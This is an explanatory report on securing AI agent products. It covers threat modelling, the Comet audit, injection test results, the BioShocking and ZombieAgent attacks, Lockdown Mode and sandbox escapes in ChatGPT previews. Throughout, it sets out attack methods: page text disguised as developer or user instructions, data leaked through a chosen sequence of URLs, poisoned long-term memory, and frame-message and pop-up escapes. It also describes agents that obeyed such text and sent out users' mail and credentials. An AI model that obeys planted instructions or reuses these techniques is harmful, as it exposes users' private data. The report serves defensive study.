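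OpenAI offers a quicker way to compare agents. A team lists everything the agent can reach, then identifies the worst thing it could complete before an independent decision could stop it. Without web access, the inbox assistant could at worst produce a misleading summary, but with web access it could send a stranger a copy of the mailbox, which nobody could undo.

For each threat, the team can change the design, drop the feature, accept the risk or pass some of it to someone else. In this example, ordinary software could block any web address that the model has composed. The link in the delivery notice would still work, because the assistant copies it unchanged. Where a team cannot remove a risk, Trail of Bits' *Continuous TRAIL* (2025) advises recording why and preparing a procedure in case the harm occurs.

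### Checking the result

A test has to check more than whether the model refused. OpenAI suggests hiding harmful instructions in otherwise useful content, following their path to the affected system, and confirming that the boundary limited the outcome. If the inbox assistant tries to email a stranger and the software blocks it, the design passes the test even though the model followed the hidden instructions.

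Standard tests can't fully replace threat modelling, because a feature can score well on them while most of the threats on a team's list remain untested. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and Bray, 2026) maps six public test suites onto a grid of 24 cells, which combines four kinds of target with six kinds of technique and is based on STRIDE and 932 research papers about attacks on language models. The three main suites, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, covered different cells but together filled at most a quarter of the grid. No standard test covered service disruption, although published attacks of that kind had made models use 46 times as many tokens.

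The threat model also goes out of date. Trail of Bits recommends updating it whenever a change adds a component, a trust zone, a new kind of actor, or a connection between zones. For each new connection, the team should consider whether it breaks an earlier assumption or gives anyone access they did not have before. The inbox assistant's makers had probably assumed that nothing left the system except a summary for the user. The delivery-link feature breaks that assumption, and a team that reviewed only the new code could miss this.

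### The Comet audit

Before Perplexity launched Comet, a browser with a built-in AI assistant, it hired Trail of Bits to test the assistant. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* describes how a threat model led to working attacks, including an exploit that the firm recorded in April 2025.

Trail of Bits used its own procedure, TRAIL (Threat and Risk Analysis Informed Lifecycle). The firm developed it by extending Mozilla's method for assessing single components to whole systems and the connections within them. In the lightweight version, analysts stop after writing threat scenarios, each describing how an attacker might misuse one connection across a trust boundary. In the comprehensive version, they investigate further, rate the severity and difficulty of each attack, and recommend specific fixes.

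For Comet, the firm identified two main trust zones. The user's computer held browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, while Perplexity's servers ran the chat and agent sessions. The assistant had tools to fetch pages, control the browser and search the browsing history, all of which moved data between the zones. The analysts concluded that an attacker who could steer those tools might extract private data from sites where the user was signed in, and they then tried to do this themselves.

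They found four techniques that worked:

- **Summarisation instructions.** The user had asked for a summary of a page, and the assistant often followed directions on the page about how to produce one.
- **Fake security mechanisms.** The assistant was more likely to comply when a page presented its demands as a safety measure, such as a CAPTCHA, the kind of test that websites use to keep out bots.
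- **Fake system instructions.** The assistant often acted on page text formatted to look like instructions from its developer.
- **Fake user requests.** It did the same with page text formatted to look like a message from the user.

The analysts built five exploits from these techniques, some of which combined two. In all five, when the user asked for a summary of a page that the attacker controlled, the assistant took the user's email from Gmail and sent it to the attacker's server. In most, a link on the attacker's page led the browser to Gmail, where the user was already signed in, and the assistant treated the email as part of the page. In another, one page falsely stated that the user had authorised sharing personal information, and a second page relied on that statement. The design error there was accepting the text of a web page as the user's permission.

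One exploit used a fake warning that the analysts had accidentally misspelled. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. If they had tested only the correctly spelled version, they would have recorded the attack as a failure and missed a flaw that Perplexity needed to fix.

Trail of Bits made five recommendations:

1. Threat-model AI features from the beginning, with methods that cover prompt injection.
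2. Give system instructions, user input and outside content different levels of trust.
3. Test the product regularly against a library of injection techniques, including deceptions that take several steps.
4. Give an agent only the permissions that its job requires.
5. Validate, filter and monitor what reaches the model, as with any other untrusted input.

It is hard to give inputs different levels of trust while the model receives everything as one sequence. Limiting permissions doesn't depend on the model, but it conflicts with the product's purpose, since people want a browser assistant partly because it can use the sites where they are signed in.

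Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, credited the audit with helping to find and close these gaps before launch. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so the audit shows that the attacks were possible but not how often they worked. The analysts first used the diagram to find the dangerous tools by looking for connections between the zones, then worked out what text would cause their misuse.

### Shared threat models for browser agents

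In January 2026 Trail of Bits published a general version of the model, based on assessments of several browsers with AI agents. It did not name them, because the vendors had declined to coordinate disclosure with the firm, so outsiders cannot check which products had which flaws. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* uses four trust zones: the agent's chat, the outside servers that run the model, the individual websites the user visits, and the rest of the internet. It then defines four ways in which data can cross between them improperly:

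| Class | What happens |
|---|---|
| INJECTION | Untrusted text enters the chat |
| CTX_IN ("context in") | Private data from a website or the browsing history enters the chat |
| REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in") | Data from the chat changes something on a website or in the browser |
| CTX_OUT ("context out") | Data from the chat leaves in a request to the outside |

The scheme is useful because it shows what each combination allows an attacker to do. With INJECTION alone, the researchers got an agent to assert that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. Adding CTX_OUT let them leak the conversation, and adding CTX_IN as well let them leak private data from other sites. The three together are equivalent to Willison's trifecta. In one test, a malicious Instagram direct message was enough to extract contact names or snippets of other messages when the user asked for a summary.

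Combining INJECTION with REV_CTX_IN produced a less obvious attack. When the user asked for a summary of a malicious page, the agent silently signed her in to the attacker's account. She might then type private information into it, believing the account was hers. The agent needed only untrusted text and the ability to change something, with no access to private data at the start. Willison had said Meta was wrong to mark that combination as safe.

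The outward channel is hard to close. In the tests, Trail of Bits got data out through requests that involved only approved domains, and through ordinary web searches. The zeros in the table for the inbox assistant are therefore a target, because a real block would probably let some data through.

W3C is working on threat models that many developers could share. In June 2025 it opened a work item on AI in the browser. *Work Item* (Onofri, 2025) divides the subject into AI functions that a browser offers to websites, AI extensions, agents such as OpenAI's Operator that use a browser, and agents that interact with each other through common protocols. By 11 September Onofri had started a separate model for web agents. Later that month, Ran (2025) proposed that two W3C groups produce the AI models jointly.

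This work is at an early stage. W3C has also released a first draft of a threat model for the whole web, which CADE's *W3C publishes draft threat model to guide security reviews of web standards* describes as a reference for reviewing new standards. W3C's Security Interest Group has endorsed the June version of W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), but W3C itself and its members have not. The guide is for people who write web standards, and W3C lets them choose their own framework.

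Shared threat models can also all miss the same threat. *WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers*, from May 2026, argues that earlier work on these browsers looked only at prompt injection and overlooked the scams that websites already use on people. A fake shop can deceive an agent with false prices, without any hidden instructions. For the inbox assistant, the list of threats therefore also includes ordinary phishing emails, which might fool the assistant itself.

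### How much do threat models miss?

A list of threats can always be extended, so it is hard to measure what is missing. Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov noted in *ThreMoLIA* (2025) that researchers had no agreed benchmark for judging a threat model. The three were developing an AI tool, also called ThreMoLIA, to write threat models for applications that contain language models.

The following year, some of the same researchers instead tested threat modelling on two programs that their makers had deliberately filled with flaws, so the right answers were known (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026, *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*). AzureGoat, a cloud application, had 7 flaws, and VulnBank, a banking application with an AI support assistant, had 63. The researchers gave diagrams and descriptions of the programs to ThreMoLIA, which ran on OpenAI's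 GPT-5, and to Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which derives threats from STRIDE. For each flaw, an expert then judged whether any of the listed threats described it.

ThreMoLIA's best results covered 65 of the 70 flaws, and the Microsoft tool covered 39. The gap was widest for the AI support assistant, where ThreMoLIA found all 10 flaws and the Microsoft tool found none. More documentation did not always help. On VulnBank, ThreMoLIA covered 46 flaws from the diagram alone, 54 with some extra documents and 52 with more. Merging the last two lists gave the best figure, 58. If merging pools the lists, each contained flaws that the other missed, which is a good reason to run such a tool more than once.

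The comparison favours ThreMoLIA in some ways. Its developers ran the test and compared two merged ThreMoLIA runs with a single run of the Microsoft tool. They did not count irrelevant threats against either tool, so one that listed every conceivable threat would have scored 100%, even though the team using it would have had to read the whole list. GPT-5 might also have seen the two applications in training, although the researchers changed the applications' names to reduce that risk.

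*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied a real system that is much closer to the inbox assistant. A small or medium-sized company used it to process customers' emails and attachments with language models and to write market reports. The system had 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 outside parties, which makes 166 combinations of system element and threat type under the STRIDE scheme. The researchers applied three published methods designed for AI systems and compared the results with the ten main risks for language-model applications listed by OWASP, a non-profit software security group. Nine of the ten applied.

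Two of the methods covered four of the nine risks, and the third, based on STRIDE, covered three and missed prompt injection. None identified excessive agency, giving an AI system more power than its task needs. This is a serious gap because excessive agency is the main problem with the inbox assistant's new feature. All three methods also missed risks from outside suppliers, unsafe handling of the model's output, leaks of the system's instructions, and misinformation. The study covered only one system, and the researchers had to judge which threats matched which risk, so another team might have counted somewhat differently.

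Seven of the company's developers then read a report on the results. They preferred the one method that came with a software tool, and they asked for templates, short training sessions and a link to their ticketing system. One admitted that the team would not have noticed the risk of data leaking through cloud services. The developers had not applied the methods themselves, so their answers show what appealed to them but not what they would keep using.

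AI tools have done worse in comparisons with human experts than in the test on vulnerable applications. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six AI tools with the work of novices and experts on two systems that used biometric sign-in. The tools' threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but the tools performed relatively poorly, especially on the threats that experts had found. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* (Zelenskiy and Sadovykh, 2025) tested three models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models worked quickly and suggested some plausible threats that were not on the list, but their output lacked the depth and reliability of expert work.

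Models have also had trouble with the simpler task of sorting known threats into the STRIDE categories. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), the best of five models reached 72% accuracy on threats to 5G mobile networks. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations and found that special training in telecommunications or security did not consistently help. Larger models generally did better, but still not well enough to be reliable. Most of the models in these studies are well behind those available in late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

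Scandariato and colleagues, cited by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues, found that people also tend to miss threats when they do STRIDE analysis by hand, and that the process is relatively slow. None of these studies took place inside a frontier AI company or followed a threat model long enough to see whether it prevented an attack.

A bad threat model can also be hard to recognise. Shostack + Friends' *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling* examines one that Claude wrote for a small program in response to a prompt from a magazine article. Claude found real flaws, but its list of things to protect mixed valuable data with methods of attack and their consequences, which made the list hard to act on or check for gaps. The firm called the result "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert". It concludes that developers need to know enough about threat modelling to notice when an answer looks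 odd, though it has an interest in that conclusion because it sells training in the method.

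## How well do safeguards in AI products hold up against hostile content?

A company can make its model less likely to follow planted instructions, or it can limit the harm the model can do after following them. Most products do some of both and also ask for the user's approval at certain points. Models have become much more resistant in the companies' own tests, but researchers have bypassed both kinds of protection in products already in use.

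### Resisting attacks and removing abilities

Developers lower the chance of failure mainly by training the model on web pages, emails and files that contain planted instructions, and rewarding it for carrying on with the user's task. They may also add a classifier, a separate program that checks incoming text or proposed actions and blocks whatever looks like an attack. Automated red-teaming, in which a program, often another AI model, writes attacks, tests them and produces variations on those that succeed, gives developers more examples to train on.

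Product teams like these safeguards because the agent keeps all its abilities, but nobody knows in advance which text will get through. A classifier can also stop legitimate work, and making it stricter usually causes more false alarms.

Alternatively, the company can remove some of the agent's abilities. It can block requests to outside sites, run the agent's code in isolation from the user's other data, or let the agent read one folder instead of a whole drive. As with the inbox assistant's blocked outward channel, rewording the attack doesn't help the attacker unless the restriction leaves another route open. However, the user can no longer use the agent for tasks that need the removed ability.

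### Injection test results

Anthropic publishes most of the figures that outsiders can use, mainly in its system cards, the long reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat noted that the February 2026 card broke down attackers' success by product type, number of attempts and safeguards in use.

The table below also draws on Willison (2025) for the launch of Anthropic's browser extension, on Anthropic's account of its browser defences for Opus 4.5, and on The Decoder for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Only the Opus 5 results, from July 2026, are close to current.

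| Model | Setting | Attacker's tries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude for Chrome, August 2025 | Browser, without user approvals or added safeguards | 123 test cases | 23.6% |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Browser, model alone | 100 per environment | 8.0% of attacks |
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Browser, with improved safeguards | 100 per environment | 1.4% of attacks |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Restricted coding environment, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
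| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Operating a computer's screen, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | The same, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | The same Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |

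These rows don't form a single trend because they come from different tests that measure different things. The Opus 4.5 figures are the share of all attacks that succeeded. At a 1.4% success rate, an attacker who tries 100 times succeeds 1.4 times on average, although the successes may be concentrated in the easiest environments. The 200-try figures for Opus 4.6 show how often an attacker succeeded at least once within 200 tries, which is closer to what a victim would care about.

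The Opus 4.6 results also depended heavily on the setting. No attack succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but attacks succeeded most of the time when the model was operating a screen, so a single "injection rate" for a model means very little.

Repeated attempts helped the attacker, but less than independent attempts would have. At a 17.8% success rate per attempt, eight independent attempts would have about a 79% chance of at least one success. The attacker against Opus 4.6 needed 200 attempts to reach roughly that figure. Some scenarios were probably easy and succeeded early, while others resisted almost every attempt. A persistent attacker would therefore do better to look for a weak scenario than to keep trying a strong one.

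In the browser tests around Opus 4.5, the safeguards outside the model made more difference than the choice of model. Without safeguards, the attack success rates for the four models Anthropic tested ranged from 8.0% to 13.8%. With the improved safeguards, all four fell to between 1.4% and 2.4%. The older safeguards lowered Opus 4.5's rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%.

No attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which is a big improvement. The Decoder reports that Anthropic says the model is nearly immune to prompt injection in the company's own software. But 129 scenarios can't establish that the true success rate is zero. If attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time, a test of 129 independent scenarios would produce no successes about once in 20 runs. Real attackers also invent scenarios that the testers did not include.

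On the Gray Swan test, where Opus 5 did best, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had rates of 2.6% and 2.8%. Even 2.0% matters for a popular product. In the invented campaign against 20,000 users of the inbox assistant, an attacker who tried 15 times on each user and succeeded against 2.0% of users would compromise 400 people, or 1,100 at Opus 4.8's rate.

These numbers have probably changed again with later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some cases. The card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November with its own section on injection, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the topics of a review.

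Comparable figures for OpenAI's and Google's products are scarce. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder, but this doesn't help customers compare products. The clearest figure for Google comes from its competitor Anthropic, which published results in spring 2026. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a web page that summarises those results, covers a Gray Swan test of 14 models in 19 scenarios. Attackers with 100 tries succeeded up to 75.6% of the time against Google's Gemini models and 4.8% against Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The summary is not fully reliable, since it gives Mythos Preview's rate for a single try as 0.1% in one place and 0.6% in another. It also covers only models that were current in the spring, tested without whatever protections Google builds into its products.

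### BioShocking

A model that recognises a dangerous request in most settings can still miss it when an attacker changes the setting. LayerX, a browser security company, demonstrated this with an attack it calls BioShocking, after a video game whose hero lives in a false reality.

LayerX researchers built a web page containing a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, such as 2 + 2 = 5, and asked six AI products to solve it. Five were browsers with built-in agents: OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, Fellou, Genspark and Sigma. The sixth was Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. Once the agents had learned that the game had its own rules, the last step was to fetch sign-in details from a code repository where the user was already signed in. All six fetched the details, which LayerX had put in a plain text file for the test, so no real secrets leaked.

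The design error was to judge whether an action was dangerous by how the model interpreted its situation. Copying a password out of a repository has the same effect even if the agent treats the task as a game.

LayerX lists how each company responded:

| Company | Product | LayerX's report | Outcome, according to LayerX |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Atlas | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Perplexity | Comet | 20 October 2025 | Closed or ignored |
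| Anthropic | Claude extension for Chrome | 26 January 2026 | Patch failed |
| Fellou | Fellou | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Genspark | Genspark Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |
| Sigmabrowser | Sigma Browser | 30 October 2025 | No response |

Perplexity's outcome is a little surprising because the company had paid for the Comet audit before launch. Anthropic received its report six months before it released Opus 5, so the failed patch may be weak evidence of how well the extension holds up today. LayerX gives no success rates, and it sells browser protection.

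The general weakness has outlasted these products' versions of it. In testing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's reviewers found it somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that could make a harmful request look legitimate. They had seen a similar susceptibility to fiction and role-play in Opus 5. Those tests used harmful requests from users, not text planted on a web page, so they don't show that BioShocking would still work. But they suggest that a good score on standard injection tests doesn't prove a model can resist this kind of framing.

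### Asking the user first

LayerX recommends that an agent ask the user before it reads data from any site where they are signed in. It argues that asking, for example, whether to copy data from the user's GitHub repository would have stopped this attack. That seems right in this case, because someone who had asked for help with a puzzle would wonder what GitHub had to do with it.

User confirmation requires a person to approve an action before it takes effect, though it doesn't make the model harder to fool or remove any of its abilities. It works best when the person can see that something is out of place, which depends a lot on what the question contains. A question that names the data and its destination gives the user a chance to notice a problem, while "Allow the agent to continue?" is nearly useless. Ordinary software, rather than the model, should write the question based on the pending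 action, because a model that has been fooled may describe the action in the attacker's terms.

People tire of approval requests mainly because nearly all of them are harmless. Suppose an agent asks its user for approval 20 times a day, and one request in 10,000 results from an attack. On average, she will approve about 10,000 ordinary requests over 500 days between one hostile request and the next, so "yes" will have been the correct answer every time she can remember. Reading each request carefully also takes up some of the time she hoped to save by using an agent.

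Agents that work in the background make this worse. A request may reach the user's phone hours after she set the task, when she no longer remembers the details, and the agent stops working until she answers.

A company can have its agent ask for approval only before actions that the user can't undo, such as a payment or a message to a new recipient. LayerX also suggests letting users set limits at the start of a session, with restrictive limits as the default. An agent with permission to use only one website for one task needs to ask less often. Protection then depends less on the user's attention and more on how well the product enforces those limits.

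### ZombieAgent

Blocking only part of a route for sending data out can leave enough of it open for an attacker to use. The network security company Radware (2026) described ZombieAgent, an attack on ChatGPT that continued the company's earlier work on an attack called ShadowLeak.

Both are prompt injections that take effect when the user asks ChatGPT for something routine, such as a summary of the inbox. ChatGPT can then collect mail and files and send them out without the user clicking on anything.

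After the ShadowLeak attack, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from adding data to web addresses. ZombieAgent got round this by giving ChatGPT a set of finished addresses, as Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions* explains. ChatGPT opened the addresses unchanged, but the ones it chose spelled out the stolen data one character at a time. Leaking a whole mailbox this way would take a very long time, but a six-digit sign-in code takes only six requests.

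The same trick would defeat the simple block proposed earlier for the inbox assistant, which stops web addresses the model composes but lets copied links through. That block works only if unchanged addresses carry no private information, which is true of each address alone but not of a choice among several.

ZombieAgent could also outlast the conversation where it began. Radware's researchers got ChatGPT to store malicious rules in its long-term memory, so that it would repeat the hidden actions whenever the user came back. Radware says the attack could also spread by having the agent forward the hostile message to the victim's contacts.

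All this happened on OpenAI's servers, so an employer's security software, which monitors the employer's network and its employees' computers, would have recorded nothing. This is perhaps the most awkward part of the finding for business customers, because almost no one but the AI company could notice an attack.

Radware reported the flaw in September 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December, according to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* (2026). OpenAI now stops the agent from opening links from emails, except some well-known public ones. A tracking link for a single parcel would probably not be exempt, so the same rule would break the inbox assistant's delivery feature.

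It is doubtful that criminals ever used the technique. A Radware vice president said in the announcement that attackers were "already exploiting" the blind spot created by such agents, but the legal notice at the end classes that remark as a forward-looking statement, which could turn out to be wrong.

Complete isolation is hard to achieve as well. When ChatGPT runs code to analyse a file, it uses an environment that OpenAI designed to be cut off from the internet. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) revealed a path out that OpenAI had overlooked. A single malicious prompt could send the user's messages and uploaded files through it without any request for approval.

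### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode, OpenAI's strictest public answer to these leaks, is a single setting that closes many of the routes by which data can leave ChatGPT. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for enterprise, education and healthcare plans. On 4 June, OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts and to small businesses that manage their own subscriptions. The announcement says the setting is meant for a small group of highly security-conscious users, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most people don't need it.

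The most important change in Lockdown Mode is to web browsing. ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent showed that when ChatGPT visits an attacker's site live, the attacker can receive stolen data through the text of the address or through the choice of addresses. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads only cached pages, which are copies that OpenAI already holds. No live request leaves OpenAI's network, so the attacker's server receives nothing. However, search results may be old or missing.

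OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page gives the current list of effects:

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached pages only |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary replies or fetch them from the web; users can still upload and generate images |
| Deep research, which compiles long reports from many sources | Off |
| Agent mode | Off |
| Canvas, a workspace for documents and code | Users cannot let its code use the network |
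| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse them, but can work on files that the user uploads |
| Connected apps on personal and small-business accounts | No live access or changes where these conflict with the mode's protections; the finance and shopping features are off |
| Connected apps in workspaces run by an administrator | The administrator chooses |
| Memory, uploads, shared conversations, use of chats for training | No change |
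| Codex | No change to its network access |

The restriction on images may look odd, but loading an image from the web can send data out just as a page visit can.

Connected apps in company workspaces are the largest remaining opening. Lockdown Mode doesn't turn them all off, because some companies can't work without them. OpenAI advises administrators not to enable any action in an app they don't trust, or to let ChatGPT make changes in a trusted app if an outsider might see the result. For example, a comment on a public code project could carry stolen data out as easily as a web address could. Reading from a trusted app carries less risk of sending data out, but it gives an attacker more private data to try to steal. OpenAI's guidance rates uses of apps as high or medium risk, and none as low risk.

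A user can also turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. This makes the setting more convenient, but people are most likely to turn it off when they want live web access or an agent, which are the features that create the risk. Lockdown Mode does not change how memory works, so a hostile file could in principle plant a false note during a protected chat, and ChatGPT might act on it later in an unprotected one.

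OpenAI acknowledges that planted text can still reach the model through a cached page or an uploaded file and make an answer wrong. It also says data may still leak through enabled apps, newly discovered techniques or "unforeseen combinations of capabilities".

### Elevated Risk labels

The February announcement also introduced a standard "Elevated Risk" warning for a few features in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex. OpenAI applies it to network-related features whose risks the industry has not yet fully addressed. One example is the setting that lets Codex use the internet, perhaps to look up documentation. The settings page explains what will change, what could go wrong and when the access makes sense. The developer can then limit Codex to particular sites and kinds of request.

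The label does not protect users who ignore it. It is useful because it separates the decision about risk from the many small approvals that come later, and presents that decision when the user is already thinking about settings. A developer who allows three documentation sites once is probably better protected than one who approves each visit.

OpenAI will remove a label when it judges that better safeguards have made the feature safe enough for general use. It has set no public test or threshold for this, so customers can rely only on the company's judgement when a label disappears. Publishing the success rate of attacks, with the number of attempts, would make the change much easier to assess.

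### Two flaws in ChatGPT's HTML previews

In the autumn of 2026, two groups of researchers disclosed flaws in a ChatGPT feature that has little to do with the model. The feature turns HTML, the code that describes a web page, into a small working page inside a chat. That code could come from anyone, so ChatGPT runs it in a sandbox, a restricted frame with a different web address from the rest of the site. Browsers prevent a page at one address from reading a page at another, so the small page should not be able to read the user's conversations.

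*Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026) describes how the research team at Parameter Labs used a graph to escape ChatGPT's sandbox. To draw interactive graphs, ChatGPT loaded MathLive, a mathematics library with its own on-screen keyboard. Loading the library also installed a listener for messages about the keyboard in the main ChatGPT page. Browsers let frames exchange messages even when they can't read each other, and the receiving side has to check who sent them. MathLive's listener accepted messages from any address. A message could include new page content, which the library placed in the main page, outside the sandbox.

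As another protection, ChatGPT ran outside code only from a list of approved sites. This failed too, because one site on the list could return code of an attacker's choosing. The attacker's code then ran as part of chatgpt.com, in the session of whoever had opened the page. The researchers confirmed that the code could list a victim's conversations, retrieve a private one and send data from it to an outside server.

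The first working version of the attack posed little threat, because the victim had to connect an app that the researchers controlled. The researchers then found that an ordinary shared conversation could hold both the graph and the preview. In the most reliable version, the victim opened the shared link and clicked the Preview button once. In another, the preview opened by itself a few seconds after the page loaded, and the researchers reproduced this three times in a separate account. MFA would not have helped, because the victim had already signed in.

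OpenAI rated the report's severity P1 and fixed the flaw on 26 October. Willison (2026), in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*, independently explains the chain and calls the $5,000 bounty a bit cheap for something so serious.

Check Point, the security company that also found the hidden path out of ChatGPT's code environment, escaped from the same previews by a different route. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) quotes the company's explanation. ChatGPT intercepted a preview's direct attempts to open a new window, but the underlying sandbox's permissions still allowed pop-up windows and let them leave the sandbox. The researchers created another frame inside the preview, which gave them a version of the pop-up function that ChatGPT had not intercepted. The new window was free of the sandbox's restrictions, including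 those Lockdown Mode relied on.

An attacker could deliver the hostile content through a prompt, a customised version of ChatGPT or a shared chat. In the desktop app, data could leave without a click. The attacker also controlled what the window displayed, and could show a fake ChatGPT update to persuade the victim to download malware. The headline of TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* refers to the victim's entire chat history, but this may mean only the history of the open conversation, since Check Point told The Hacker News that the Parameter flaw was the one that let code make requests in the victim's name.

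OpenAI fixed the pop-up flaw on 18 September, more than five weeks before it fixed the other one. Both allowed an escape from the preview, but fixing the first evidently did not lead OpenAI to the second. The pop-up flaw was particularly unwelcome for people who had turned on Lockdown Mode, because they had given up live browsing, agents and deep research to keep data from leaving, and a feature for displaying web pages could still let it out.

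Graphs and previews could easily have passed separate reviews. A graph that listens for messages from its own keyboard is harmless on a page where nothing hostile can send one, and a preview that can send messages is harmless if nothing acts on them. A team would have had to consider the two features together to find the problem. A product with 20 features has 190 such pairs, and adding one more feature creates another 20, not counting groups of three.

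Nobody can test all of these, but developers can make each part less dependent on the others. If MathLive's listener had rejected messages from unknown senders, it would have been safe alongside any preview. Similarly, ChatGPT would not have needed to catch every attempt to open a pop-up if the sandbox's permissions had blocked them. Developers could have made either change without foreseeing the attack.

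## How do security teams and product leaders decide what ships?

A company that can't test every combination of features has to choose what to examine and then decide which of the remaining faults it can accept. Frontier AI companies publish little about how they do this. The best public evidence is their job advertisements, which describe the duties of a role but not the results of the work.

### From proposal to release

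Suppose the makers of the inbox assistant still want it to open the links in delivery notices. At most software companies, a security engineer would first review the design, before anyone had written much code. A trust boundary that takes an afternoon to move on a diagram can take months to move in a finished product. Security staff call this early work "shifting left", towards the start of the timeline. Anthropic's job advertisement *Application Security Engineer* uses the phrase and lists training other engineers in security among the duties. The reviewer has to look at how the model, the mailbox and the web fit together because, according to Google Cloud, the vast majority of AI security issues appear only after a company builds the model into a product and lets it act.

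In the threat-modelling session, the team plans to block web addresses that the model composes. Because ZombieAgent bypassed a similar block, the team also limits the assistant to the websites of a few known couriers, which an attacker probably can't monitor.

Code review then checks that the block covers every route to the web, including images and redirects. Anthropic wants its engineers to build tools for this, since people can't read every change closely. Other staff attack the working product. OpenAI's *Offensive Security Engineer, Agent Products* describes someone who reviews code and architecture, breaks into agents such as Codex and Operator, and works with the developers until the fix works. The testing is continuous because the products change fast. A company may also hire outside testers, as Perplexity did for Comet. These testers don't share the team's assumptions, but they test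 only one version, and the product may be different a month later.

If the product leader approves the launch, the feature usually goes to staff first, then to a small share of customers, and then to everyone. The developers keep a switch that turns the feature off without a new release. They also watch for signs of attack, such as a sudden rise in blocked addresses. Google's *Senior Software Engineer, Product Security, DeepMind* (2026) lists both maintaining threat models and on-call shifts among the same engineers' duties, so the person who reviewed a design may also have to respond when it fails.

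Software still ships with flaws. In a recent security sprint, more than 250 people used OpenAI's newest models to search the company's own systems and found flaws in software already in use. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* charts how many urgent and high-priority findings staff marked as finished each week, but warns that this doesn't prove a fix was deployed and independently checked.

### Who can block a launch

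Anthropic wants application security engineers who can "drive consensus without direct authority". An engineer without that authority who thinks a feature is unsafe has to persuade the product team or take the objection to someone more senior. In *Security Engineer, Agent Security*, OpenAI similarly asks for people who are comfortable influencing product plans and who will balance security with performance and usability. According to Google DeepMind's *Group Product Manager, Agent Security*, even the manager in charge of agent security products has to win support from directors, vice-presidents and senior vice-presidents.

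Google describes DeepMind's product security team as the "single point of accountability" for the security of DeepMind's products, but doesn't say whether the team can stop a launch. If it can't, it could be blamed for launches it had no power to prevent. Google's *Senior Security Engineer, Agentic Red Team, DeepMind* (2026) describes the closest thing to a formal gate. This team attacks DeepMind's own agents and keeps a library of attacks to help set release criteria for new models. Although someone still has to enforce the criteria, agreeing on them months ahead strengthens the security side because nobody then has to argue for a delay just before an announced launch.

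Companies sometimes ship a feature with a weakness they know about. Anthropic's *Application Security Engineering Manager* lists "risk acceptance" among the things the manager's team must have procedures for, alongside threat modelling, design reviews and code reviews. Anthropic doesn't say there who may accept a risk. At many software companies, the security engineer describes the risk and gives advice, and the leader responsible for the product decides whether to accept it. More serious risks go to more senior executives. The product leader can fund a fix and has to answer for any harm, but usually also gains most from launching on time, which is a good reason to require a second signature for the worst risks.

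Companies rarely publish these records. One for the inbox assistant, with invented details, might read:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Risk | A stranger's email can make the assistant write a false summary |
| Estimate | 200 users a month |
| Existing limits | The assistant cannot send mail and can open only couriers' websites |
| Reason for accepting | No known training method removes the problem, and each summary links to the original email |
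| Accepted by | Head of the mail product |
| Expires | After 90 days, or when the assistant gains any new way to act |

The expiry condition matters a great deal when the product changes weekly. The head of the mail product accepted the risk of false summaries when the assistant could do little besides summarize. If in March another group lets the assistant pay invoices, a false summary could cost users money, and without the condition the old approval would still appear to cover that risk.

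### Central reviewers, embedded engineers and shared components

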